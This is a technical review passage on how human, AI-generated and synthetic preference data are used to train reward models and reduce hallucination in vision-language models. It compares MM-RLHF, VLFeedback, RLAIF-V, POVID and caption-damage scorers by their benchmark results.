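In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to rank up to four answers to the same question, score each one on three criteria and write down their reasons. This gives more information than a choice between two answers, which carries no reason, or a correction, which covers only one answer. The resulting dataset has more than 120,000 preference pairs, twelve times as many as LLaVA-RLHF. A model trained on these pairs won far more comparisons than before, but it gave just as many hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench.

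### From 10 million samples to 120,000 pairs

Zhang and colleagues started with over 10 million questions about images from existing datasets, including the one behind LLaVA-RLHF. They split longer conversations into single questions and added questions about videos and questions that test safety.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the image questions into three types to decide which to keep. Multiple-choice questions made up 4.1% of the pool. They classed the rest as long if GPT-4o's answer exceeded 128 characters (12.2% of the pool) and as short otherwise (83.7%). They then set the ratio of long, short and multiple-choice questions to 4:5:1, which more than tripled the share of long questions.

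They then used CLIP to turn each image, or the first frame of each video, into a vector. They grouped the vectors into 100 clusters and drew questions at random from every cluster, so that one common kind of picture would not dominate the sample. They did not remove questions with similar wording, because a question like "What is happening here?" has a different answer for every image.

This left 29,997 questions, of which 23,763 were about images, 4,235 about videos and 1,999 about safety. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B answered the image and safety questions, and three models answered the video questions. Ranking four answers without ties gives six pairs, and ranking three gives three pairs, so the full set would have produced about 167,000 pairs. Ties probably explain much of the difference from the actual number, since two answers with the same rank do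 not form a pair.

More than 50 annotators worked on the rankings for two months. Eight researchers checked their work periodically and had poor annotations redone. The paper's main text gives an average of over 8 minutes per long image question, while an appendix gives 6. At those rates, the 9,575 long questions alone took between 960 and 1,280 hours of work.

### Scores, reasons and ties

Annotators gave each answer a grade from one to five on each of these criteria:

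- **Faithfulness:** do the objects, attributes and relationships in the answer match the image?
- **Helpfulness:** does the answer deal with the question and follow the user's instructions?
- **Ethics:** is the answer safe and fair, and does it respect privacy?

They noted a short reason for each answer's scores, then ranked the answers overall and explained the ranking.

The top grade for faithfulness requires an answer to be exceptionally precise and to "include useful additional details". A correct but plain answer gets the second-highest grade. So even the faithfulness grade depends partly on how informative an answer is.

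The preference pairs also omit the separate scores, recording only that one answer ranked above another. LLaVA-RLHF instructed workers to compare hallucinations first. MM-RLHF asked annotators to consider all the criteria together, so each annotator had to decide how heavily to penalise a small invented detail in a fuller answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods make little use of the individual scores and reasons.

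When several answers were equally bad, the annotator wrote a correct one, which became the preferred answer. When they were equally good, the annotator introduced an error into one of them, and that version became the rejected answer. The error was a wrong option for a multiple-choice question or a changed detail in a long answer.

Both methods produce pairs from questions that would otherwise yield none. Planting an error works like a correction in reverse, because the two answers are nearly identical apart from the mistake. However, a person invented the mistake, and a model might never make it.

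Zhang and colleagues defend the cost of human annotation with examples where GPT-4o ranked answers badly. One geometry question asked for the length of a side but did not give enough information to find it. GPT-4o ranked a wrong answer first, while the human annotator pointed out that the problem could not be solved. Another question asked about a detail that was not in the image. Several models answered anyway, while a person could correctly respond that the image did not show it. These cases are hand-picked, but they are the kind of question a model needs to learn to decline.

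### A reward model that writes a critique first

An ordinary reward model learns only from which answer won, so it doesn't use the written reasons for the ranking. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to write a critique of an answer and then score the answer with the critique as extra input. They built it from LLaVA-OneVision-7B (LLaVA-OV-7B), a 2024 successor to LLaVA.

Let $c$ be the critique of an answer $y$, and let $c_w$ and $c_l$ be the critiques of the preferred and rejected answers. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

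$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\phi(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t})\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w, c_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l, c_l)\big)\big]$$

The first training objective is supervised fine-tuning on the critiques. The second is the usual reward model loss, except that the score also depends on the critique. During training, the score uses critiques from the dataset, because the model's own early critiques would be unreliable. After training, the score uses critiques the model writes itself.

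The annotators' notes were accurate but very short, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o expand them, with instructions to keep to what the annotators had said and not to speculate.

They tested the reward model on 170 pairs from their own dataset. They measured both pairwise accuracy and strict accuracy, which is the share of questions for which the model orders every pair correctly.

| Critiques | Pairwise accuracy | Strict accuracy |
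|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% |
| Short human critiques in training | 79% | 57% |
| Expanded critiques in training | 85% | 67% |
| Human critiques also supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

GPT-4o scored 74% and 50% on the same test.

The differences between versions in this table are uncertain. The paper's results for separate categories fit a total of 46 questions, so the rise from 57% to 67% amounts to five questions. The 50% for the version without critiques may also be a mistake, because combining that version's category results gives 57%, and the same calculation reproduces the overall figure for every other version. If 57% is right, the short human notes did not improve strict accuracy, and the improvement came entirely from expanding them. Zhang and colleagues also write that training on the short notes brought no significant gain.

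Expanded critiques helped most on long answers, where strict accuracy rose from 40% without critiques to 100% with them. It also rose from 60% to 80% on video questions, but fell by 10 points on both short and multiple-choice questions. Each category has just ten questions, so only the change for long answers is large enough to take seriously. That change is also the most plausible, since the fault in a long answer may be a single phrase that a critique can pick out.

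The last row of the table is closer to an upper limit than to a result, because a human note that an answer contains hallucinated content almost reveals the verdict. The model rarely makes mistakes when given such notes, so its main weakness seems to be detecting errors. Sampling several critiques and averaging the scores made the results worse, because one of the critiques was occasionally wrong.

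The model also did poorly on hallucinations outside its own dataset. On the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, it chose the better answer 50.5% of the time, which is about chance, while GPT-4o did so 67.6% of the time.

### Giving clear-cut pairs more weight

Zhang and colleagues then trained models with their own version of DPO, called MM-DPO. It uses every pair of answers with different ranks, whereas many other methods keep only the hardest pairs. But the difference between the best and worst of four answers is usually clearer than that between the third and fourth. MM-DPO therefore uses the reward model to weight each pair, which Zhang and colleagues call dynamic reward scaling.

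Let $\delta$ be the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ in the DPO loss becomes

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w\,(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

The default settings are $\beta_0 = 0.1$, $w = 0.5$ and $k = 0.5$. If the two scores are equal, $\beta$ stays at 0.1. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, then

$$\beta(2) = 0.1 \times \big(1 + 0.5 \times (1 - e^{-1})\big) \approx 0.132$$

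However large the lead, $\beta$ cannot go above 0.15.

In the earlier DPO example, the log-ratios were $+2$ for the better answer and $-1$ for the worse one. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.132 increases the margin inside $\sigma$ from 0.3 to about 0.4 and makes that pair's effect on the model about 24% stronger, which is a modest change. Zhang and colleagues also stop $\beta$ from falling below 0.1, so the pair keeps its normal weight and the annotators' preference stands even when the reward model gives their preferred answer the lower score.

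Researchers working on text models had adjusted $\beta$ using the log-ratios of the model being trained, without a separate reward model. This did not work for Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that a multimodal model's own signal is too weak, or that their hand-ranked data contained too little noise for the method to filter out.

### Better-liked answers, the same hallucination rate

The table shows LLaVA-OV-7B before and after MM-DPO.

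| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WildVision win rate | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| LLaVA-Bench | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| MMHal-Bench average score (0 to 6) | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 38.54% | 38.54% |
| CHAIR-s | 44.0% | 41.67% |
| POPE F1, adversarial variant | 87.1 | 87.7 |

The win rate, which Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *WildVision*, is the share of questions on which GPT-4o judges a model's answer to be better than Claude 3 Sonnet's. On the test's 500 questions, LLaVA-OV-7B won 76 comparisons before training and 186 after.

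On MMHal-Bench, 37 of the 96 answers contained a hallucination both before and after training, but the average score rose. Under the usual rule, a hallucinated answer scores at most 2, so the other 59 answers must have averaged at least 5.4 out of 6 after training. Sun and colleagues' model had changed in the same way, giving more informative answers but no fewer hallucinated ones. If the CHAIR-s test used 300 descriptions, which is consistent with the reported percentages, seven fewer descriptions named an absent object after training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

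Two smaller models improved less. InternVL2-1B's win rate rose from 41.8% to 49.0%, but its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench barely changed, going from 55.2% to 55.4%. LLaVA-OV-0.5B had the smallest rise in win rate, from 12.6% to 14.6%, but the largest fall in hallucination rate, from 49.0% to 46.3%. Win rates are hard to compare between models, because InternVL2-1B started far ahead of LLaVA-OV-7B even though it scored lower on every other conversation test.

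No experiment in the paper isolates the reason for this split, so the explanations below are interpretation.

The ranking mixes several qualities, so an answer could rank higher because it was more complete, better organised or safer. The four models that wrote most of the answers were also among the strongest of their time. If they seldom hallucinated, most pairs of answers would have taught the model about differences other than hallucination.

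Other models wrote all the answers, so LLaVA-OV-7B's typical hallucinations may be rare among the rejected ones. Corrections had also worked best on the model that made the errors. However, when Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-OV-7B write eight answers to each question and used reward models to rank them, the results were far worse than with the human rankings. That experiment changed both the judge and the source of the answers, so it is unclear which change made the results worse.

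Zhang and colleagues kept the vision encoder fixed, so training could not improve the model's vision. They also added an imitation loss to keep training stable and chose its weight by trial. This loss can push a small model to copy details that only a larger one could detect. Accuracy fell slightly on two tests with high-resolution or real-world images, which fits this explanation.

**The judge may have been biased.** GPT-4o judged the WildVision comparisons and also wrote some of the training answers, so it may favour a style that LLaVA-OV-7B learned from it. Such a bias could explain only part of the result, since Lu and colleagues found that their test ranked models in almost the same order as users' votes did (a correlation of 0.94).

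The most likely causes seem to be the fixed encoder and inherited mistakes. The safety results are consistent with this. The average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, although fewer than 2,000 of the questions were about safety. To refuse a harmful request, a model mostly needs to respond differently to what it already perceives, so a fixed encoder matters less.

### How far annotators agree

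A ranking is useful only if another careful person would rank the answers in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe their quality checks but give no figure for agreement between annotators.

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did measure it in *Omni-Reward*, while building a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. The annotators were three PhD students from the research team. They wrote down a criterion for comparing two answers, such as accuracy about colours or ease of reading. Then all three independently judged which answer met it better, or whether the two were equal.

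The team discarded 23% of the instances because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the three could not agree. Removing this 38% left 3,725 pairs, so there must have been about 6,000 originally. Disagreement eliminated roughly one in five of the pairs with a sound criterion.

Jin and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, where 1 means annotators always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. They fairly call this substantial agreement, but their annotators had similar training and a written criterion. Annotators who must also decide for themselves how to weigh accuracy against helpfulness, as MM-RLHF's did, would probably agree less often.

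Throwing out the contested pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the comparisons that people disagreed on, so a reward model's score will overstate its performance on ordinary preferences.

Writing the criterion down does solve one problem with overall rankings, which is that they merge truthfulness with helpfulness. The same two answers can now receive opposite labels, one for accuracy and one for detail. Jin and colleagues trained a reward model on 248,000 ordinary pairs and 69,000 pairs for which GPT-4o had written a criterion. Its accuracy on questions about images, with ties as a third option, was 60.2%, compared with 49.8% when the criterion pairs were left out. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because the test used the same format as the omitted pairs.

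### Votes from public comparison sites

Public comparison sites, such as WildVision and the one behind Chou, Dunlap and colleagues' *VisionArena* (2024), collect votes from people who come to use the models with their own pictures and questions. The voters are unpaid and get no list of criteria, though WildVision lets them add a reason for their vote.

Unlike paid annotators, these voters know what they wanted from the answer, but they may be unable to check whether the answer is correct. Someone who asks for the name of a plant usually can't tell whether the name is right, and they aren't required to spend 8 minutes finding out.

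Visitors to WildVision also leave the answers unchanged when neither wins. Of the 8,076 votes, 12% were ties and 16% were votes that both answers were bad. In these cases, an MM-RLHF annotator would have written a good answer or deliberately added an error.

Even so, users agree with experts almost as often as experts agree with one another. Chou and colleagues had three experts judge 100 VisionArena comparisons. Leaving out ties, users agreed with the experts 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 56% and 59%, so much of the disagreement is about whether either answer is better. Lu and colleagues found that WildVision's users agreed with two experts 72.5% of the time.

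Agreement of this kind does not rule out a shared bias. To look for one, Chou and colleagues added style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only feature, their model can be written as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \eta z\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is the normalised difference in length between their answers, and $\eta$ measures how much length sways voters. $\eta$ was 0.27 across all questions and 0.46 for requests to describe an image, the highest of any category. If two models are equally strong and their answers differ in length by one unit of $z$, the longer answer should win about 57% of votes overall and 61% for image descriptions.

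Chou and colleagues suggest that both models usually get the main content of a picture right, so users judge the answers on style instead. Voters called both answers bad in only 11% of votes on descriptions, compared with 31% on homework questions. But CHAIR finds invented objects in picture descriptions. If voters reward length and overlook false details in these descriptions, training on their votes could encourage hallucination.

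The users and images also differ from those in a planned dataset. Chou and colleagues believe most of their users live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in technical fields. To protect privacy, they removed content with human faces before releasing the data, so it contains few examples of people, who are among the things models most often invent.

Chou and colleagues state that the votes measure preference, not factual accuracy, and one of their experiments illustrates the difference. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on 100,000 conversations that users of the site had held with leading models, without using the votes. The fine-tuned model scored 56.9 on WildVision's test, against 47.2 for Meta's official chat version of the same model. On HallusionBench, the expert-written set of yes-or-no questions, it got 45.2% right and the official version got 48.6%. Meta trained its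 version on more than 3 million examples, so the two models differ in the amount of training data as well as its source.

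## Replacing the human judge with models, edited captions and automatic checks

MM-RLHF's 120,000 preference pairs took more than 50 annotators two months. A strong model can score several times as many pairs for a few hundred dollars, and a short program can turn good captions into bad ones at almost no cost. How much human labels still add depends on the outcome being measured. In the most controlled comparison so far, human corrections improved the hallucination score most but made answers fit preferences worse. One of the cheap substitutes nearly matched them on hallucination and did much better on preference.

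### A strong model that scores the answers

In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) replaced human annotators with GPT-4V. They gathered 82,400 questions and requests about 67,000 images from existing datasets, including medical images, documents and prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. At least four models, drawn at random from a pool of twelve, answered each one. The pool ranged from small open models to GPT-4V.

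GPT-4V then received the image, the question and four answers, scored every answer for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics, and explained each score. In each pair, the answer with the higher average score was marked as preferred. Tied pairs were discarded, which left 399,400 pairs. Scoring one set of four answers cost $0.004, compared with the $0.30 Sun and colleagues had paid for a single human judgement. The whole dataset would have cost about $330 to score.

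To check the scores, Li and colleagues had people compare the answers in 200 of the pairs. People agreed with GPT-4V 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. On prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, they agreed with GPT-4V 71% of the time and with one another 69% of the time. GPT-4V therefore looks about as good as another annotator at judging overall quality, but this is weaker evidence that it can spot hallucinations. Some of its disagreements with people arose because it misread the image. Its scores for helpfulness and faithfulness also had nearly the same distribution, and Li and colleagues suspect that being helpful raised an answer's faithfulness score.

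GPT-4V gave its own answers an average score of 4.70 out of 5, and gave those of the next best model 3.95. Its answers were probably better, but a judge may also favour its own style.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the pairs with DPO and called the result Silkie. Its average score on MMHal-Bench rose slightly, from 2.89 to 3.02 out of 6. To test whether the ratings captured anything a simple rule would miss, they also trained one version to always prefer the longest answer and another to always prefer GPT-4V's. On the perception part of MME, a general test of visual abilities, these rules lowered the model's score from 1,439 to 1,334 and 1,210 respectively, while the real ratings raised it to 1,540. The ratings therefore carried information beyond an answer's length and authorship. Training the model simply to imitate GPT-4V's answers produced a higher score on this test, 1,583.

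### An open model that checks one claim at a time

Training on GPT-4V's scores passes on the judgement of a stronger model, which is no help to someone who has no stronger model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, therefore looked for a way to get good feedback from open models of similar ability. Their method makes the judge's task easier:

1. The model being trained answers the same question several times with different random seeds, so the answers differ in content but share a style.
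2. A language model splits each answer into single claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and leaves out opinions.
3. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question about the image. An open multimodal model, the checker, gives a probability for "yes" and for "no".
4. A claim counts as false if "no" is more probable than "yes". The answer's score is minus the number of false claims.
5. Two answers with different scores form a preference pair. The method keeps at most two pairs per question and drops some more, so that preferred and rejected answers differ in average length by less than one word.
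6. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, then answers new questions, and the cycle repeats.

People agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs when the checker judged answers claim by claim, but with only 66.7% when it judged whole answers. Before training on this feedback, LLaVA 1.5-7B named an absent object in 54.5% of its descriptions on Object HalBench. In a comparison of the two methods, training on the claim-by-claim pairs cut this to 20.6%, while training on whole-answer judgements cut it only to 53.1%.

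The same comparison included GPT-4V's scores from VLFeedback, which agreed with people on 92.3% of pairs and brought the rate down to 37.9%. Li and colleagues found only 76% agreement in their own check. Agreement evidently depends on which pairs people see and what they have to judge, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

In the most demanding test, OmniLMM-12B checked its own claims. Human judges found hallucinations in 52.7% of its MHumanEval answers before training and 35.6% after, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V. A model can learn from its own checks because answering a question about one claim is easier than writing a whole description, and models' yes-or-no answers sometimes contradict their own descriptions, as Sun and colleagues had noticed. The method uses those contradictions as a training signal, so it can't correct a mistake that the model would also make when asked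 directly. The quality of the checker also matters. When OmniLMM-12B replaced the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT as the checker for LLaVA 1.5, agreement with people fell to 90.0% and the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 33.0% instead of 20.6%.

An answer can get a better score by claiming less, because it then has fewer claims to get wrong. Matching the lengths of the answers only partly prevents this, since an answer could fill the space with opinions, which the second step ignores. In practice, the answers do not seem to have become less useful. On a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built, LLaVA 1.5's answers beat GPT-4V's overall in 16.2% of comparisons before training and 22.5% after.

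Training also yields a reward model without further training, because the log-ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ from the DPO loss can rank new answers. Yu and colleagues divided it by the number of tokens, because the plain sum tends to favour short answers. Generating 32 answers with the trained LLaVA 1.5 and selecting the one with the highest score lowered its hallucination rate on MHumanEval from 44.5% to 39.7%.

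### Errors planted in good answers

A third approach needs no judge. POVID takes 17,000 examples from LLaVA's fine-tuning data, treats the original answers as the preferred ones, and has GPT-4V add mistakes to each to create the rejected ones. The mistake may be a wrong colour or position in a description, or a conclusion based on an invented detail in a piece of reasoning. Nobody compares the answers, so there is no agreement rate to report. The label is correct as long as the original answer is better than the altered one, although some of LLaVA's original answers contain hallucinations too.

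The planted errors have to be plausible. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* used GPT-4 to plant errors that a person could not detect without seeing the image. Training worked less well when a less capable model planted the errors or when the rejected answers carried obvious tags. A model can learn to avoid clumsy errors from the wording alone, without learning to check the image.

In the same paper, the model being trained produces its own errors. A program cuts each sentence of a good answer at a random point and has the model finish it with about 99% of the image's tokens hidden. The model then completes the sentence with what is usual. For example, it described a blue and red jetliner in a photograph as white. If the new answer means nearly the same as the original, the program tries again, up to five times in all.

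After training on 5,000 such pairs, LLaVA 1.6-7B gave answers that people would probably prefer. Its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 80.9 to 86.3, and it mentioned 75.6% of the objects in test images, up from 68.1%. But its score fell from 2.75 to 2.71 on a version of MMHal-Bench whose judge is given the image. Regenerating the bad answers during training raised that score to 2.99.

### Comparing the substitutes

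Yu and colleagues ran the same hallucination tests on models trained with all three kinds of feedback. The table gives the rates before and after training, in per cent. HA-DPO is another method that generates the worse answers automatically.

| Feedback | Model | Object HalBench | MHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V's scores (VLFeedback) | Qwen-VL-Chat | 40.4 → 27.1 | 61.0 → 54.1 |
| Claims checked by LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 54.5 → 10.5 | 67.1 → 44.5 |
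| Claims checked by the model itself | OmniLMM-12B | 19.4 → 4.5 | 52.7 → 35.6 |
| Planted errors (POVID) | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 54.5 → 48.1 | 67.1 → 67.8 |
| Generated errors (HA-DPO) | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 54.5 → 39.9 | 67.1 → 53.4 |

Claim checking did best by a wide margin, and POVID did not change the overall rate. But the methods used different amounts of data and sometimes different models, and only claim checking trained the model on its own new answers in every round.

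*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* removed some of these differences by comparing datasets of equal size, and human corrections did best against hallucination. The fuller results for LLaVA 1.6-7B lead to a different conclusion. The MMHal-Bench scores come from the judge that sees the image, and the last column gives the share of objects in an image that the model's description mentions.

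| Training pairs | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| Human corrections (RLHF-V) | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7% |
| GPT-4V's scores (VLFeedback) | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0% |
| Planted errors (POVID) | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |
| VLFeedback's best answers, with planted errors as the rejected ones | 3.33 | 86.7 | 68.7% |

Human corrections lowered the model's LLaVA-Bench score by almost 9 points, and its descriptions covered fewer objects. The mixture in the last row got nearly the same hallucination score and the highest LLaVA-Bench score, but the model's score on MM-Vet, the test of general visual abilities, fell from 43.9 to 38.0. The smaller gaps in the MMHal-Bench column may be due to chance.

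Li and colleagues concluded that AI preferences improve a model more than RLHF-V's human preferences do. The LLaVA-Bench results in the table support this conclusion, but the hallucination results contradict it.

The source of the good answers also made little difference. Planting errors in answers from LLaVA 1.5, which is weaker than the model being trained, worked about as well as planting them in answers from GPT-4V (3.01 and 3.02 on MMHal-Bench, 88.6 and 86.8 on LLaVA-Bench).

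Another experiment in the paper kept RLHF-V's images and questions, but the model wrote its own answers during training and LLaVA 1.6-34B picked the better of each pair. The resulting model scored 3.27 on MMHal-Bench and 79.7 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 3.26 and 70.6 after training on all 5,700 human corrections. Because the experiment changed both the judge and the source of the answers, the weaker LLaVA-Bench result may be due to RLHF-V's answers, which came from another model, and not to the human labels. Either way, for someone who already had the images and questions, paying for the corrections would not have improved either score.

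Planted errors are much less suitable for training a reward model. A reward model trained on POVID ranked 99% of new POVID pairs correctly but only 24% of RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One trained on RLHF-V ranked 86% of RLHF-V pairs correctly but only 12% of POVID pairs. The edited answer is always the worse one in POVID and the better one in RLHF-V, so these results would be expected if the reward models had learned to recognise edited text instead of errors. Reinforcement learning with the POVID reward model collapsed. A reward model trained on VLFeedback was stable enough to use, but its results were not reliably better than DPO's, and it ranked only 54% of the human-corrected pairs correctly.

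### A scorer trained on captions with one fact changed

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues built a reward model without human preference labels and with almost no training. They began with captions from PixMo, a public collection in which people described images. A program then damaged each caption, most often by changing a colour, number, size or position, so that "two brown horses beside a red fence" became "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Sometimes it shuffled the sentences, attached the end of another caption or substituted a caption from a different image. Making 22,000 pairs of original and damaged captions took ten seconds on one processor core.

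The scorer reads the internal state of Qwen3-VL, which stays frozen. Let $h_i$ be the vector that an intermediate layer of the model holds for the $i$-th token of answer $y$, and let $N$ be the number of tokens. The score is

$$s_w(x, y) = w^\top \bar{h}, \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

Only $w$ changes in training. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL it consists of 2,048 numbers. Training takes $B = 8$ pairs at a time and compares every original caption, with score $s_i^+$, to every damaged one, with score $s_j^-$:

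$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s_i^+ - s_j^-]\big)$$

This is the usual reward model loss with extra comparisons between captions of different images.

The choice of layer mattered more than any training setting. The best layer was 4 below the top in the 2B model and 12 below in the 8B and 32B models. In the 4B model, the best layer beat the last by 5.8 points. Li and colleagues chose the layers using Multimodal RewardBench, which has human labels, so the method did use human judgements at one point.

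On VL-RewardBench, the 32B scorer picked the better answer in 72.4% of pairs, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. The two performed about equally on two other benchmarks. With 15,000 training pairs each, damaged captions also produced a better scorer than pairs from RLAIF-V (between 67.9% and 70.9%, against 66.0%). This comparison favours the captions, because they are longer and gave the scorer more than twice as much text. When Li and colleagues trained the whole model and left out test pairs that overlapped with RLAIF-V's data, the scorer trained on RLAIF-V reached 72.7%, close to the 74.7% of the best caption scorer.

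Such averages can mislead. On the safety questions in Multimodal RewardBench, the 2B scorer was right 99.8% of the time and the 8B scorer 18.7%, but neither had learned anything about safety. They had learned opposite biases about answer length, and length happened to predict the right answer.

#### Two scorers with the same benchmark score

Li and colleagues then sorted the damaged captions by how much the damage lowered CLIP's rating of the match between caption and image. They trained one scorer on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two were nearly tied on five main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 60.3% and 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the scorer trained on the largest drops did better, with 78.4% against 72.0%. On reasoning it did worse, with 56.8% against 63.4%.

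The mathematics of a linear scorer helps to explain this. Let $d$ be the difference between the average vectors $\bar{h}$ of an original and a damaged caption, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of a penalty on large weights. The best $w$ then satisfies

$$w^* = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, w^{*\top} d)\; d\big]$$

So $w^*$ is an average of the differences in the training pairs, weighted towards the pairs that are still hard for the scorer. Different kinds of damage give different averages. A benchmark measures only whether a scorer puts the benchmark's own pairs in the right order, so two quite different scorers can do equally well on it. The equation describes an idealised version of the training, so it explains the result but does not strictly prove it.

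CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a text, and in 43% of the pairs the change came later than that. The "invisible" group came from those pairs, so the two scorers may differ partly because one was given changes near the start of a caption and the other was given changes near the end.

#### Learning from the model's own errors

A scorer can do well on benchmarks and still be little help in choosing among a model's captions. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-VL write 16 captions for each image and used a scorer to choose one. The scorers trained on captions with planted errors did no better than the model's single most predictable caption. When the pool contained both an unaltered caption and a copy with one planted error, these scorers ranked the unaltered one higher at least 93% of the time. But they couldn't tell which of 16 unaltered captions was the most truthful, because a model's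 own mistakes don't look like random substitutions.

So Li and colleagues collected real mistakes by automatically checking the model's own outputs and pairing correct ones with wrong ones. They checked captions against CHAIR's list of objects and answers to questions against the known answers. This gave 3,462 pairs, 70% of them from questions. After retraining on these pairs, the scorer's choice among 16 captions had a CHAIR-s 5.1 points lower than the most predictable caption (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). On a set of caption prompts it had not trained on, the reduction was 4.1 points. Better choices could have reduced errors much further. Across the four tests, the most predictable captions named an absent object about 37% of the time, the retrained scorer's choices 32%, and the best possible choices 8%.

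The retrained scorer was a worse judge of other models' answers. Its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, and from 76.9% to 68.8% on the hallucination pairs. On the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, however, accuracy rose from 53.3% to about 54%, and a 4B version whose training continued from the earlier scorer improved a little on VL-RewardBench. The claim in the paper's abstract that the retrained scorer did worse on every reward benchmark is therefore slightly too strong. Still, anyone choosing between the two 2B scorers by benchmark would have picked the earlier one, which, unlike the retrained one, did not reduce hallucination.

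Finally, Li and colleagues trained the model on pairs of its own answers, using one round of DPO. They compared pairs selected by the 8B scorer, pairs verified by the automatic checks, and pairs in which the "better" answer was chosen at random.

| Training pairs | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 |
| Picked by the scorer | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 |
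| Verified | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 |
| Random | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 |

Random labels, which contain no information about what is true, produced more than half of the best reduction in CHAIR-s. The drop from 44.6% to 41.2% amounts to 17 of the 500 test captions, so it could be partly luck. The scorer's pairs gave the lowest CHAIR-s, but they also shortened the captions by 7%. The verified pairs did best on CHAIR-i, which shorter captions do not automatically lower. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the selection method made a difference here.

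CHAIR supplied the labels for the verified caption pairs and also measured the results, so the gains show that the model's captions mentioned fewer absent objects from COCO's 80 object categories. It is unknown whether the captions were more accurate about colours or positions, or as informative as before. Li and colleagues note that an independent test such as POPE would be needed.

### The case for keeping people

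Zhang and colleagues argued for human annotation in MM-RLHF partly because GPT-4o had judged unanswerable questions badly, and partly because they got poor results when they replaced people with reward models. RLAIF-V makes those poor results weaker evidence for human annotation, since its judge model also failed when it judged whole answers but succeeded when it judged single claims.

The unanswerable questions are harder to dismiss. A claim checker checks for false statements, and a planted error makes a true statement false. Neither method is designed for questions that have no answer, where the best response is to decline.

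Training a reward model on human preferences does not guarantee that it will detect hallucinations. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, MM-RLHF's reward model performed at chance, while Li and colleagues' 2B scorer, trained only on damaged captions, got 76.2% right. The 2B scorer was built on a much newer model, which may explain a good part of the gap.

The caption scorers were also weak at judging overall quality. Even the 32B version was right on only 47.5% of VL-RewardBench's 181 general pairs, which is about chance for a set that size. Several reward models that did train on preference labels reach 75% or more on these pairs, although MM-RLHF's scored 45.0%. Training on damaged captions seems to teach a scorer what is false in an answer but very little about which of two true answers is better, which it has to learn from somebody's preferences.

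Methods that avoid preference labels also rely on human work. People wrote the PixMo captions, labelled COCO's objects and made the judgements used to calculate every agreement rate. But human writing is not necessarily a good signal. Li and colleagues trained a scorer to prefer people's captions to Qwen3-VL's captions of the same images, and it learned to recognise human authorship. It got 36% on Multimodal RewardBench and chose captions with more hallucinations than a random pick would have.

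### Making scarce human data go further

Some work in 2026 tries to get more out of the human preferences that already exist. Text-only preferences are plentiful, and Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, used them to train a judge of multimodal answers. The judge writes out its reasoning and then names the better answer, and it earns a reward when the verdict matches the label and the output has the right format. Training has three main stages:

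1. The judge learns from 400,000 text-only preferences, after a warm-up on 40,000 examples with written reasons.
2. It learns from 20,000 multimodal preferences in which a caption by GPT-5 replaces each image or video. An extra step then trains it to reach the same verdicts from the image itself.
3. It learns from 20,000 preferences with the real images and videos.

The 8B judge reached 75.9% accuracy on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for a similar judge trained only on the multimodal preferences. Accuracy fell to 68.8% without the first stage but only to 72.6% without the third. Most of the skill of comparing answers apparently carries over from text. On the hallucination pairs, accuracy rose much more in the 4B model (from 65.4% to 80.5%) than in the 8B model (from 74.5% to 78.2%). Wang and colleagues did not use the judges to train another model, so the judges' effect on hallucination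 rates is unknown.

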